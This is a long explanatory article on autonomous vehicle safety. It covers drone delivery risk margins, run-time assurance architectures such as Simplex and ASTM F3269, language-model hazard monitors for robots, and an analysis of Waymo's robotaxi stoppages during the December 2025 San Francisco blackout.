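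The damaged drone in Waco could still make a controlled landing, but the one in Michigan could not and had no other response available. Losing even one of six propellers can be hard to survive because, in a regular six-rotor layout, the controller generally has to shut down the opposite motor as well to keep the drone level and stop it spinning. The other four must then each produce 50% more thrust, and near the ground the drone has little time to make that adjustment.

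Avoiding the cable therefore matters more than recovering from hitting it. The February test showed that an MK30 can detect a drone above it, but a cable one centimetre thick and ten metres away takes up only about 0.06 degrees of a camera's view.

### Limiting the flight before take-off

Because every fallback can fail, regulators also limit where drones may fly. In the United States, the FAA sets the conditions of Amazon's service in operations specifications. The FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025) covers a change that would let Amazon use the MK30 for testing and training at the Pendleton range.

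European and British authorities use a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which divides the space around a route into three parts. The flight geography is where the operator intends to fly. The contingency volume surrounds it and gives a drone that has strayed room to turn back or hover. If the drone leaves that volume too, the operator or an automatic system ends the flight, and the drone should come down within the ground-risk buffer, a further strip of land that the operator has assessed for people.

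The drone's speed and height largely determine the size of these margins. At 30 m/s, a drone that takes one second to detect that it has left its route travels 30 metres in that time. If it then turns back at a bank angle of 30 degrees, the turn has a radius of v²/(g × tan 30°), or about 159 metres. The contingency volume must therefore extend about 190 metres to each side, plus an allowance for navigation errors.

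If air resistance is ignored, a drone that loses all lift at 61 metres travels another 106 metres forward as it falls. A common rule of thumb sets the width of the ground-risk buffer equal to the drone's flying height, which would be far too narrow here. If the motors stop but the wings still work, the drone may glide much further. If it moved eight metres forward for every metre it dropped, it would cover nearly 490 metres. A termination system for a winged drone may therefore have to force it down, for example by setting its control surfaces for a steep descent.

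Flying higher would have cleared the crane in Tolleson. Its boom would have reached about 300 feet when fully extended, and the MK30 can fly at 400 feet. But a drone that falls from 350 feet (107 m) travels about 140 metres forward, so flying higher requires a larger buffer. It also brings the drone closer to crewed aircraft.

The number of people underneath matters even more. The expected number of people hit per flight hour is roughly

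N = λ × ρ × A,

where λ is the rate at which drones come down out of control, ρ the density of people outdoors, and A the area that a falling drone strikes. Suppose that λ is 1 in 100,000 hours and A is 10 square metres. Over farmland with 10 people outdoors per square kilometre, a drone would hit one person per billion flight hours. Over a suburb with 1,000, it would hit one per 10 million.

A delivery service cannot keep to farmland, because its customers live in the suburbs. Gulf News' *Amazon to bring 30‑minute drone deliveries to nearly 500 US suburbs* reports that Amazon's expansion will mostly avoid skyscrapers and major airports, which reduces the number of obstacles and aircraft but not of people at home. Amazon told CNN that it flies nearly 6,000 deliveries a day. If each takes a quarter of an hour, then at the assumed rates the drones would hit one person about every 18 years.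 At half a billion deliveries a year, Amazon's goal for the end of the decade, they would hit about 12 people a year. The real rates may be much lower, but they would have to fall considerably as the service grows for the total harm to stay the same.

Operators also set limits on wind, rain, ice and visibility. Eastern Eye's *Amazon’s drone deliveries take off in the UK* reports that the MK30 can fly in light rain, but poor weather may still prevent a flight. If Bloomberg is right about the weather in December 2024, the Oregon drones crashed in conditions that Amazon now considers acceptable. A limit based on earlier tests would not have kept them on the ground, because the software update had changed how the drones responded to rain. After any update that affects altitude sensing, Amazon would need to repeat its rain and dust tests before relying on the old limits.

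## Run-time assurance: a simple controller that takes over from a learned one

A software update like Amazon's can make earlier tests unreliable. Developers who regularly retrain a neural network have the same problem, and nobody can fully verify a large network anyway. Run-time assurance lets engineers use a neural network as a controller despite these problems. They add a monitor and a simple backup controller to the vehicle, and verify those parts instead.

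The complex controller drives or flies the vehicle, issuing commands such as a steering angle or a thrust many times a second. The monitor predicts where each command would take the vehicle and checks whether the backup could still keep it safe from there. If so, the command goes through. Otherwise, a switch blocks the command and the backup takes over while it can still keep the vehicle safe. The monitor does not have to evaluate whether the command was sensible, so the same check works for commands from a neural network, a conventional program or a person.

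The US Air Force uses such a system on its F-16 fighters, with the pilot as the complex controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet (5,200 m) to below 8,000 feet (2,400 m) in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet (900 m) above the ground.

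### From sorting lists to flying airliners

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the principle in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The design's name, Simplex, goes back to a 1998 paper he wrote with colleagues.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with two list-sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that nobody has managed to verify. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. If a quick check shows that the result is out of order, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correct answer, usually quickly.

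A vehicle is harder to protect in this way, because there may be no test of whether a steering command is correct. Sha instead tests the state that the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still stabilise the vehicle from that state, the command is safe to execute, though it may be a poor one.

He gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight control software is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the older 747 and that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

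### The safe set

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states, where a state includes everything relevant about the vehicle's motion, such as its position and speed. The constraint set, C_A, contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. The safe set, C_S, contains the states in C_A from which the vehicle will never break a rule if a given controller is in charge. A car two feet (60 cm) from a wall and moving towards it at 100 mph (160 km/h) is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

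In run-time assurance, the controller that matters is the backup. It must be able to keep the vehicle inside the safe set from every state in that set:

if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for all t ≥ t₀,

where x(t) is the vehicle's state at time t with the backup in control. Mathematicians call such a set forward invariant. A backup with stronger brakes has a larger safe set, which leaves the complex controller more freedom.

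Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance and store it as a formula, but this is very difficult for a complicated vehicle. The alternative is to simulate the backup's manoeuvre during the trip, before accepting each command. The simulated manoeuvre must break no rules and end in a small "backup set" of states that engineers already know to be safe. For a car, this could be standing still in a suitable place. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup set may be a circle that it can keep flying. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

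The mathematics covers only the dangers that engineers include in the model. If the model leaves out traffic approaching from behind, a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway satisfies every safety condition. Someone has to decide separately, and beforehand, whether stopping there is an acceptable minimal risk condition.

### Where a drone has to switch

Suppose a multirotor drone is flying at 20 m/s straight towards a boundary that it must not cross. The monitor, switch and motors together take 0.5 seconds to respond. The backup then brakes at 5 m/s² until the drone hovers. With speed v, delay τ and braking a, the backup must take over at a distance of at least

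d = vτ + v²/2a = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

The drone travels 10 metres before it starts to slow down and another 40 while braking. Once the backup is braking, the safe set contains every combination of distance d and speed v for which d ≥ v²/2a, where a is the braking deceleration. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same condition for a car approaching a wall.

If the drone's position may be wrong by up to 10 metres, a reading of 50 metres could mean a true distance of 40. The drone would then still be moving at 10 m/s when it crossed the boundary. The switch point therefore has to move out to a reading of 60 metres. The true distance could then be anywhere from 50 to 70 metres, so the backup will sometimes take control as much as 20 metres earlier than it had to.

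Other uncertainties have similar effects.

| Assumptions | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Allowance for position error | Switch point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 m | 40 m | 0 m | 50 m |
| Position error of 10 m | 10 m | 40 m | 10 m | 60 m |
| Delay of 1 s | 20 m | 40 m | 0 m | 60 m |
| Braking at only 4 m/s² | 10 m | 50 m | 0 m | 60 m |
| All three together | 20 m | 50 m | 10 m | 80 m |
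| Original example at 30 m/s | 15 m | 90 m | 0 m | 105 m |

The formula also assumes that the drone keeps a constant speed during the delay. If a faulty controller instead accelerated the drone at 3 m/s², the drone would reach 21.5 m/s in half a second, and the switch point would move out to about 57 metres. The monitor has to allow for the worst command the complex controller could give, because nobody has verified that the controller will not give it.

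### ASTM F3269, the aviation standard

Aviation authorities traditionally approve software on evidence of how its developers designed and tested it. Developers often cannot produce that evidence for a neural network or for a component from a car maker. ASTM's F3269 standard offers run-time assurance as an alternative or an addition to that evidence.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the steps from Sha's paper to the standard. In 2013, researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the term "run time assurance" to the Simplex framework. Two years later, another group extended it to several backups and levels of control, from stabilising an aircraft to planning a fleet's missions. The first edition of the ASTM standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered the flight of uncrewed aircraft. The second, *Standard Practice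 for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still intended mainly for uncrewed aircraft but may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems.

The standard keeps Sha's monitor, switch and backup, and adds an input manager, which checks incoming data. It allows more than one backup and calls each a recovery function. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these parts must meet the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. For example, if an autopilot failure could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and backup must meet the strictest requirements. This still reduces the work, because these parts are much simpler to verify than the complex function.

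The designer sets two limits. The outer limit is called the predefined bounds, and the system has failed if the aircraft crosses it. The inner limit, called the trigger threshold, is where the backup takes over. In the drone example, the boundary is the outer limit and the switch point, at 50 or 60 metres, is the inner one. After a takeover, the backup may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold and return control, or keep control and fly safely between the two limits. The standard requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and a figure like 0.5 seconds has to be based on those delays.

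The designer must also calculate the system's coverage, which F3269 defines as

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M.

D_RF is the set of operating conditions in which at least one backup is known to work, and D_M is the set in which at least one monitor is known to detect trouble. The aircraft may operate only where the two overlap, and this overlap is called the coverage. If the backup can handle winds of up to 12 m/s but the monitor works only by day, the coverage is daytime flight in winds of up to 12 m/s. Coverage is therefore a kind of operational design domain that depends on the safety equipment rather than on the complex controller's ability.

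One example in the standard comes from the German Aerospace Center, which studied cargo drones that fly low over unpopulated land. If a drone leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight so that the drone does not reach a town. Ending the flight protects people only because the operator has chosen a route with nobody underneath.

A major benefit for developers is that they can update the complex function after certification with little need to repeat the approval. This benefit would not have applied to an update like Amazon's if the monitor and backup used the same altitude readings, because changing those readings also affects the verified parts. ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

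### Choosing a fallback in an unfamiliar scene

A conventional monitor checks that quantities such as distance and speed stay within limits. A drone can satisfy all of those limits while descending onto a landing pad covered in burning debris. Researchers have therefore tried using language models, which have some general knowledge of what is dangerous, to recognise such scenes and choose a response.

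*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, an early system of this kind, designed to allow for the slowness of large language models. Before a trip, the software converts records of normal operation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar scenes close together. During the trip, it compares the current scene with its closest match in those records and raises an alarm if the match is poor. A large language model is used only after an alarm. It reads a description of the scene and decides whether the drone should carry on or go to one of several recovery regions, such as an alternative landing site. While the model is working, the drone follows a path from which it can still carry on or reach any of those regions.

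The first stage ran 20 times a second on a small onboard computer, 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over a network. If each check takes a twentieth of a second, a reply from GPT-4 takes about 18 seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 m/s covers about 360 metres. The first stage also detected anomalies better than GPT-4 did with step-by-step reasoning, even when it used a model with only about 120 million parameters. Sinha and colleagues tested AESOP on written scenarios, on simulated and real quadrotors doing a task like parcel delivery, and on simulations of real automated-car failures.

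The safety of the waiting period depends on an upper limit for the language model's response time. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a simple field test can be enough to find this limit for typical network delays. A drone that loses its signal behind a building may have to wait longer, and some of its escape routes may have closed by then.

AESOP also needs its recovery regions to be supplied by engineers or calculated beforehand. FORTRESS, a later system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), finds them during the trip. It starts with general descriptions of places to go, such as "empty flat roofs". During normal operation, a vision-language model marks matching places in the camera image, and the software stores their coordinates. Another model lists about ten general dangers, such as being near a person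 or high temperature. When a separate monitor raises an alarm, a path planner looks for a route to one of the stored places that avoids anything whose description is too similar to one of those dangers.

The researchers tested how well FORTRESS separates hazardous descriptions from safe ones on two synthetic datasets and a third from a four-legged robot exploring a room under construction. They ran FORTRESS with three different embedding models and compared it with GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, which they simply asked to classify each description. Each score below is the average of the percentage of hazardous descriptions that a method caught and the percentage of safe ones that it passed. Guessing would score 50%.

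| Test data | FORTRESS, best embedding model | FORTRESS, worst embedding model | Best of the three models asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats (synthetic) | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Road vehicles (synthetic) | 90% | 78% | 86% |
| Walking robot | 90% | 66% | 87% |

FORTRESS did best in each comparison, but with a different embedding model each time. The model that scored 97% on boats scored only 73% on the robot's data. An engineer would have to choose one model before knowing which hazards the vehicle will meet, so the best-case column probably overstates the method's performance.

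The average also combines two kinds of error that are not equally dangerous. On the robot's data, the best version of FORTRESS missed 18% of the hazardous descriptions and wrongly rejected 2% of the safe ones, while o4-mini missed none and wrongly rejected 30%. When a drone is looking for somewhere to land, rejecting a good roof leaves it with one fewer option, whereas accepting a burning roof may destroy it. o4-mini's errors would therefore be preferable if it could answer in time. Ganai and colleagues also report safer and more successful planning in simulation and with a real quadrotor.

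Both systems depart from Sha's principle, because a neural network that nobody can fully verify helps decide what is dangerous. One remedy is to limit what the network can choose. In a system for ships, *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a vision-language model can only pick from a numbered list of manoeuvres that other software has screened, though it may still pick a poor one. If its answer is late or invalid, or if no manoeuvre passes the screening, the ship holds its position and alerts its remote operators.

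### When the monitor gets bad data

The monitor often uses the same sensors as the controller it supervises. If a position sensor is off by 30 metres, the complex controller may fly towards the boundary while the monitor calculates that it is still far away.

ASTM addresses this with an input manager, which rejects impossible values and compares independent measurements using known models of how the vehicle behaves. A height reading that drops from 66 metres to zero in a tenth of a second would imply a descent at 660 m/s, so such a check could have exposed a false landing like those in Oregon. The input manager must also estimate how accurate each measurement is. If the possible position error grows from 2 to 10 metres, the monitor can move the drone's switch point from 52 to 60 metres.

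These checks work less well when the data are wrong but plausible, as camera data can be when the camera faces a low sun. The standard suggests several monitors with different methods and inputs, which helps if at least one does not depend on the camera.

Auto GCAS does not intervene if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This is a good rule for an aircraft with a conscious pilot. A driverless car has nobody to fall back on, so it needs a further backup that works with fewer sensors, even if it can only brake in a straight line.

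### Needless takeovers

Each safety margin reduces the risk of a collision but makes unnecessary takeovers more likely. With margins for all three uncertainties, the backup in the drone example takes over at 80 metres, although 50 metres would be enough on most flights.

The developers of Auto GCAS measured what pilots would tolerate. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they felt they had to. They then rated the timing and their anxiety. From the results, engineers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot indicated that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would remove all its protection. Pilots can also select a smaller margin for low-level flying, a choice that passengers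 in a driverless taxi do not have.

Another approach is to correct the command rather than replace it. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that look for the command closest to what the complex controller wants, among those that keep the vehicle in the safe set:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over the safe commands u,

where u_des is the command that the complex controller issued. On the most cautious assumptions in the table, a drone whose reading is 60 metres from the boundary can safely fly at about 16 m/s. A filter would slow it gradually to that speed, and the flight could continue. The calculation takes more computing power than a switch, however, and needs a suitable mathematical model of the vehicle.

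A larger safe set also reduces needless takeovers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes several backups instead of one, because each can recover the vehicle from some states that the others cannot. The monitor then intervenes only when none of them would work. However, engineers have to verify every backup and the rule for choosing between them.

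### Control that flips back and forth

A simple switch can become unstable at the edge of the safe set. The backup slows the drone, the monitor detects that the drone is safe again, and the complex controller speeds it up until the backup has to take over. This cycle, which engineers call chattering, could repeat several times a second. It wears out motors and brakes and gives passengers a rough ride.

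In the original Simplex design, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the backup controller stayed in control for good once it had taken over. A single false alarm could therefore end the trip. Their design lets the neural controller take control back and retrains it while the system runs, so that it becomes safer. They tested the design on a ground rover driving among obstacles and on an artificial pancreas.

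Between these extremes is a latched switch, which gives control back only when a separate condition holds. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is no longer heading for the ground. In the drone example, a takeover at exactly 50 metres leaves the drone hovering on the boundary, so a sensible condition would be that the backup has first flown it back by, say, 20 metres. F3269 recommends preventing frequent switching but leaves the method to the designer. Returning control automatically is fairly harmless for a drone that brakes near an invisible boundary, but the ISO standard for cars rules it out after a minimal risk manoeuvre.

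### When no backup is safe

Run-time assurance can keep a vehicle inside its safe set but cannot help one that is already outside. ASTM deals with this through coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that designers must close any gap in coverage with a new monitor or backup, or else prohibit operation where the gap remains. The operator then has to enforce that prohibition as a limit on trips.

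A backup may also fail to find a way out of a particular situation, even within its coverage. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe a method that does not require a verified backup. The backup proposes a complete plan for reaching safety, and the monitor checks that plan before letting the vehicle continue. If the next plan fails the check, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. They prove that the method is safe and demonstrate it with groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide. The method still needs one good plan at the start, and a plan that passed the check remains safe only if the surroundings change as the model predicted.

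That condition is much harder to meet on a street than in the air. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for situations that nobody anticipated before deployment, but the safe set depends on what engineers assumed about other people before deployment. A car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent the collision. The car could stop within 10 metres only if it were travelling at about 32 km/h or less, and within two metres only at about 10 km/h or less. No taxi service could run at 10 km/h past every occupied pavement, so its engineers have to assume that most pedestrians will stay where they are, and the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road contrary to that assumption.

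## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout, 2025: when every car asks for help at once

Besides the backup controller in each vehicle, Waymo's driverless taxis depend on a shared group of remote assistants who answer questions from the whole fleet. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars sent more requests than the assistants could answer promptly. Some cars stood in junctions and traffic lanes while they waited, and a few blocked fire crews and an ambulance. Each car was working much as its designers intended, whereas in Wuhan in 2026 one failure stopped a whole fleet of Baidu's cars.

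At a junction with dead signals, Waymo's cars follow the rule for human drivers and treat it as a four-way stop, where everybody stops and then goes in turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from three days after the blackout, adds that a car may first ask an assistant to confirm its choice. Asking helps because, from a distance, a signal without power can look much like a working one whose lamp the camera cannot make out, and a car that mistook a red light for a dead one might drive into crossing traffic. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment. In the transcript of a California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) hearing, *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer explains that the company designed them to lean towards asking.

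### From noon to midnight

At that hearing, on 9 January 2026, Waymo's lawyer cited trade secrets and would not disclose how many cars had stopped, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC the number and a timeline in a written filing. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency management departments, gives the city's account. The San Francisco Chronicle also obtained the text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, and its article appears in Mass Transit as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The table combines these accounts.

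| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own depots have lost power; emergency dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
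| 5:28 pm | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:32 and 5:37 pm | The city sends "avoid the area" messages about a fire near Grant Avenue |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car that is blocking Grant Avenue and has stopped a fire unit |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Mawakana about the same car |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of stopped cars reach their peak |
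| 8:24 pm | Mawakana tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |

The surge in requests began at about sunset. Waymo's filing does not explain the timing, but unlit signals are probably harder to recognise on unlit streets.

When Waymo suspended service, it had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. Sending them all back at once would have put hundreds of cars on congested streets, heading for a few depots that had also lost power. A widely shared video already showed Waymo cars jammed outside a depot in the Mission District. Waymo told Fortune that most passengers had finished their trips before the cars parked or returned. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon, except in areas that still had no power.

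### What the counts measure

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the CPUC's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Some later accounts, including a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, wrongly described these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, almost twice the number of cars in the area.

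After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases someone had to retrieve it. Waymo put the number of retrievals at 62, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a March hearing held by the city's supervisors.

Waymo argues that the total overstates its effect on traffic because it includes cars that were stuck in jams or waiting behind other vehicles. This objection is fair, but the total would also exclude a car that held up a junction for 110 seconds, and it counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at the March hearing to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

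The city's transport agency, SFMTA, identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. About a quarter involved several cars. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. SFMTA considers the total a serious undercount because its staff were too busy to write everything down. Emergency dispatchers took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department took 58% more. Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders had to move a car themselves, while the city has records of at least four.

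Neither set of figures measures how much delay the cars added to streets that would have been gridlocked anyway. The harm is clearest in individual cases. The ambulance set out at 5:14 pm for an address near Natoma Street, met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.

### How a small excess of requests becomes a long wait

The cars coped for five hours and then stopped coping. An example with invented figures shows how a simple queue can behave this way.

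Suppose that 1,000 cars make 12,000 crossings of dark junctions an hour, and that a car asks for help at 5% of them. That gives 600 requests an hour. Eight assistants who take one minute over each request can clear 480. The backlog therefore grows by 120 an hour, and a car that joins the queue after one hour waits

120 / 480 hours = 15 minutes.

If cars ask for help at only 3% of crossings, they send 360 requests an hour and no backlog builds up. At 4%, the assistants can only just keep up. Below that rate nobody outside the company would notice a problem, but slightly above it the waits soon become long.

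| Assumptions | Requests per hour | Cleared per hour | Backlog after one hour | Wait for a car joining then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% ask | 360 | 480 | None that grows | Short |
| 5% ask | 600 | 480 | 120 | 15 minutes |
| 6% ask | 720 | 480 | 240 | 30 minutes |
| 5% ask, and each answer takes 90 seconds | 600 | 320 | 280 | 53 minutes |
| 5% ask, with 11 assistants | 600 | 660 | None that grows | Short |

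The queue has a limit because waiting cars make no crossings, whereas the calculation assumes that the fleet keeps making 12,000 an hour. If 5% of crossings led to a request, the queue would level off at 200 cars. The other 800 would make 9,600 crossings an hour and send 480 requests, as many as the assistants can clear. But a fifth of the fleet would be standing at junctions, each car for 25 minutes.

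On a real street, the waiting cars also get in the way of others. Fortune quotes a resident who counted five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his home. Bryant Walker Smith, struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the company may have needed to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if its system treats each car as independent. If five cars stand in line and the assistants answer the first one last, the other four stay stuck until then, even though their requests have been answered. Smith therefore suspects that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests may have caused longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

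The public figures give him some support. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and KQED reports that they serve about 3,000 cars across the country. By Waymo's count, its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, an average of about 640 an hour between noon and 11 pm. Even if there were 2,000 crossings in the worst hour and the car asked for help at every one, 34 assistants taking a minute per request could have kept up. So either the answers took much longer than a minute, or few assistants were free to help in San Francisco, or the cars sent many requests for other reasons, such as another car stopped in front of them. Waymo has not published enough to show which.

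Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the supervisors that the assistants' location had made no difference and that the company can add assistants when demand rises. Waymo did not add them fast enough on 20 December.

### "Operational management failure"

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the blackout an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis on the road instead of hundreds.

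He is right about the management, but the design of the cars contributed too. According to Waymo's filing, a car waits until an assistant has dealt with its request, which is harmless when the answer comes in seconds. The filing mentions no time limit after which the car does something else. If nobody answered within 30 seconds, for example, a car could go ahead as at any four-way stop or look for a place to park at the kerb. Waymo's cars could park themselves, as many did when the company told them to. But a car already at the stop line might have had to cross the junction to find a space, and it was waiting for help with that crossing.

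Smith treats the same problem as one of definition. In his view, a car that moves on safely while it waits for advice, or that reaches a minimal risk condition, counts as Level 4. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. For four years he has campaigned for a minimum standard in the definition, and he cites the traffic jams as evidence for it.

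Koopman's remedy for the Cruise crash is for a car that has hit something to wait briefly for a remote assistant before it moves. The blackout also shows a limit to this remedy. On the evening of 20 December, a car with a person underneath it might have joined the same queue as hundreds of cars requesting help with a traffic signal. The remedy works only if the operator puts collisions at the front of the queue. According to SFCTA, Waymo has since begun to sort operational problems by priority.

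Waymo replied that the size of the outage was the main cause of the gridlock, that its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, and that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly. It told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue requiring new rules. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, also defended the company. He thought the cars could have cleared the jams themselves if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check.

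At the March hearing Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". Koopman asks for a broader admission, since Cooper's concerns the telephone rather than the decision to keep operating. Similar gaps had occurred in an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem that day only after the mayor sent a text message.

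### When Waymo should have withdrawn the fleet

Koopman thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Taken literally, that means at about 2:20 pm, when firefighters had to move one at the substation. But a single blocked street was weak evidence for suspending service, because the city had recorded six incidents on an ordinary Saturday and, by Waymo's account, the cars had been crossing dark junctions since noon without notable difficulty. People also needed the rides, because the blackout had forced the city's trains and light rail to cut their services, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

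By about 3 pm Waymo had better reasons to pause service. The outage had reached its depots, so the company knew that the outage was large and that parking and charging the fleet might soon become difficult. Dispatchers had begun to call about stopped cars. Waymo could have stopped taking new passengers in the blackout area, let the trips in progress finish, and parked the empty cars while the streets were still passable.

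Cooper told the supervisors that Waymo did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. That is a good reason to finish trips but not to start new ones. The company had also expected the power to return sooner, because the utility's estimates were too optimistic. The optimism is understandable, but if the estimate proved wrong, much of the burden would fall on people stuck behind the cars.

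After 5 pm there was little reason to delay stopping new trips. In the illustration, the queue reaches 16 requests eight minutes after the overload begins, which brings the expected wait to two minutes. An operator that stopped new trips at that point would have done so at around 5:10 pm instead of 5:55. That might have been too late for the ambulance, which set out at 5:14, but it would have kept some cars from starting new trips into the jam.

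Early action matters because a suspension takes time to work. Cars already waiting still need an answer, and cars heading to a depot have to cross more dark junctions. This is probably why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. At 8:24 pm, Mawakana wrote to the mayor that her teams had cleared the locations before seven but were still finding new ones. That timing is hard to reconcile with the city's reports, unless the later reports concerned other cars.

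The best time to withdraw was therefore about 3 pm, though that is easier to see in hindsight. The latest defensible time was shortly after 5 pm, and withdrawing then required only someone at Waymo who was watching the length of the queue and had the authority to act on it.

### Teaching the cars about the outage

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. Staff can now also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there evidence that a dark signal is dead. Jain told the supervisors that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also reported that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but Cooper could not give the supervisors a number.

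The software change addresses the larger part of the problem. If cars requested help at 1% of crossings instead of 5%, the imaginary fleet would send 120 requests an hour, which three assistants could handle comfortably. Hiring more assistants would help less, because their number would have to grow with the fleet and most would have little to do on a normal day.

The change also removes the assistants' check on the car's decisions. If, for example, they used to prevent a mistake in one of every hundred requests, a fleet that sends 600 requests an hour would make six more mistakes an hour without them. Waymo's filing does not give the real proportion. The hours when power returns may be the most difficult, because some signals in a marked region will be working again while others are still dark, and a car has to detect which is the case at each junction.

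Both the marking and the remote advice reach the car by radio. Smith points out that if the blackout had also disabled the local wireless networks, the cars could not have received any help. The cars need a sensible default for a dark junction when no message arrives, especially after an earthquake, when power and mobile networks may fail together.

### California's emergency rules

Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports an argument by Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. California was already preparing rules on part of the problem. A 2024 law, AB 1777, gave emergency officials new powers over driverless cars, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed regulations on 28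 April 2026. The emergency provisions have been in force since 1 July 2026.

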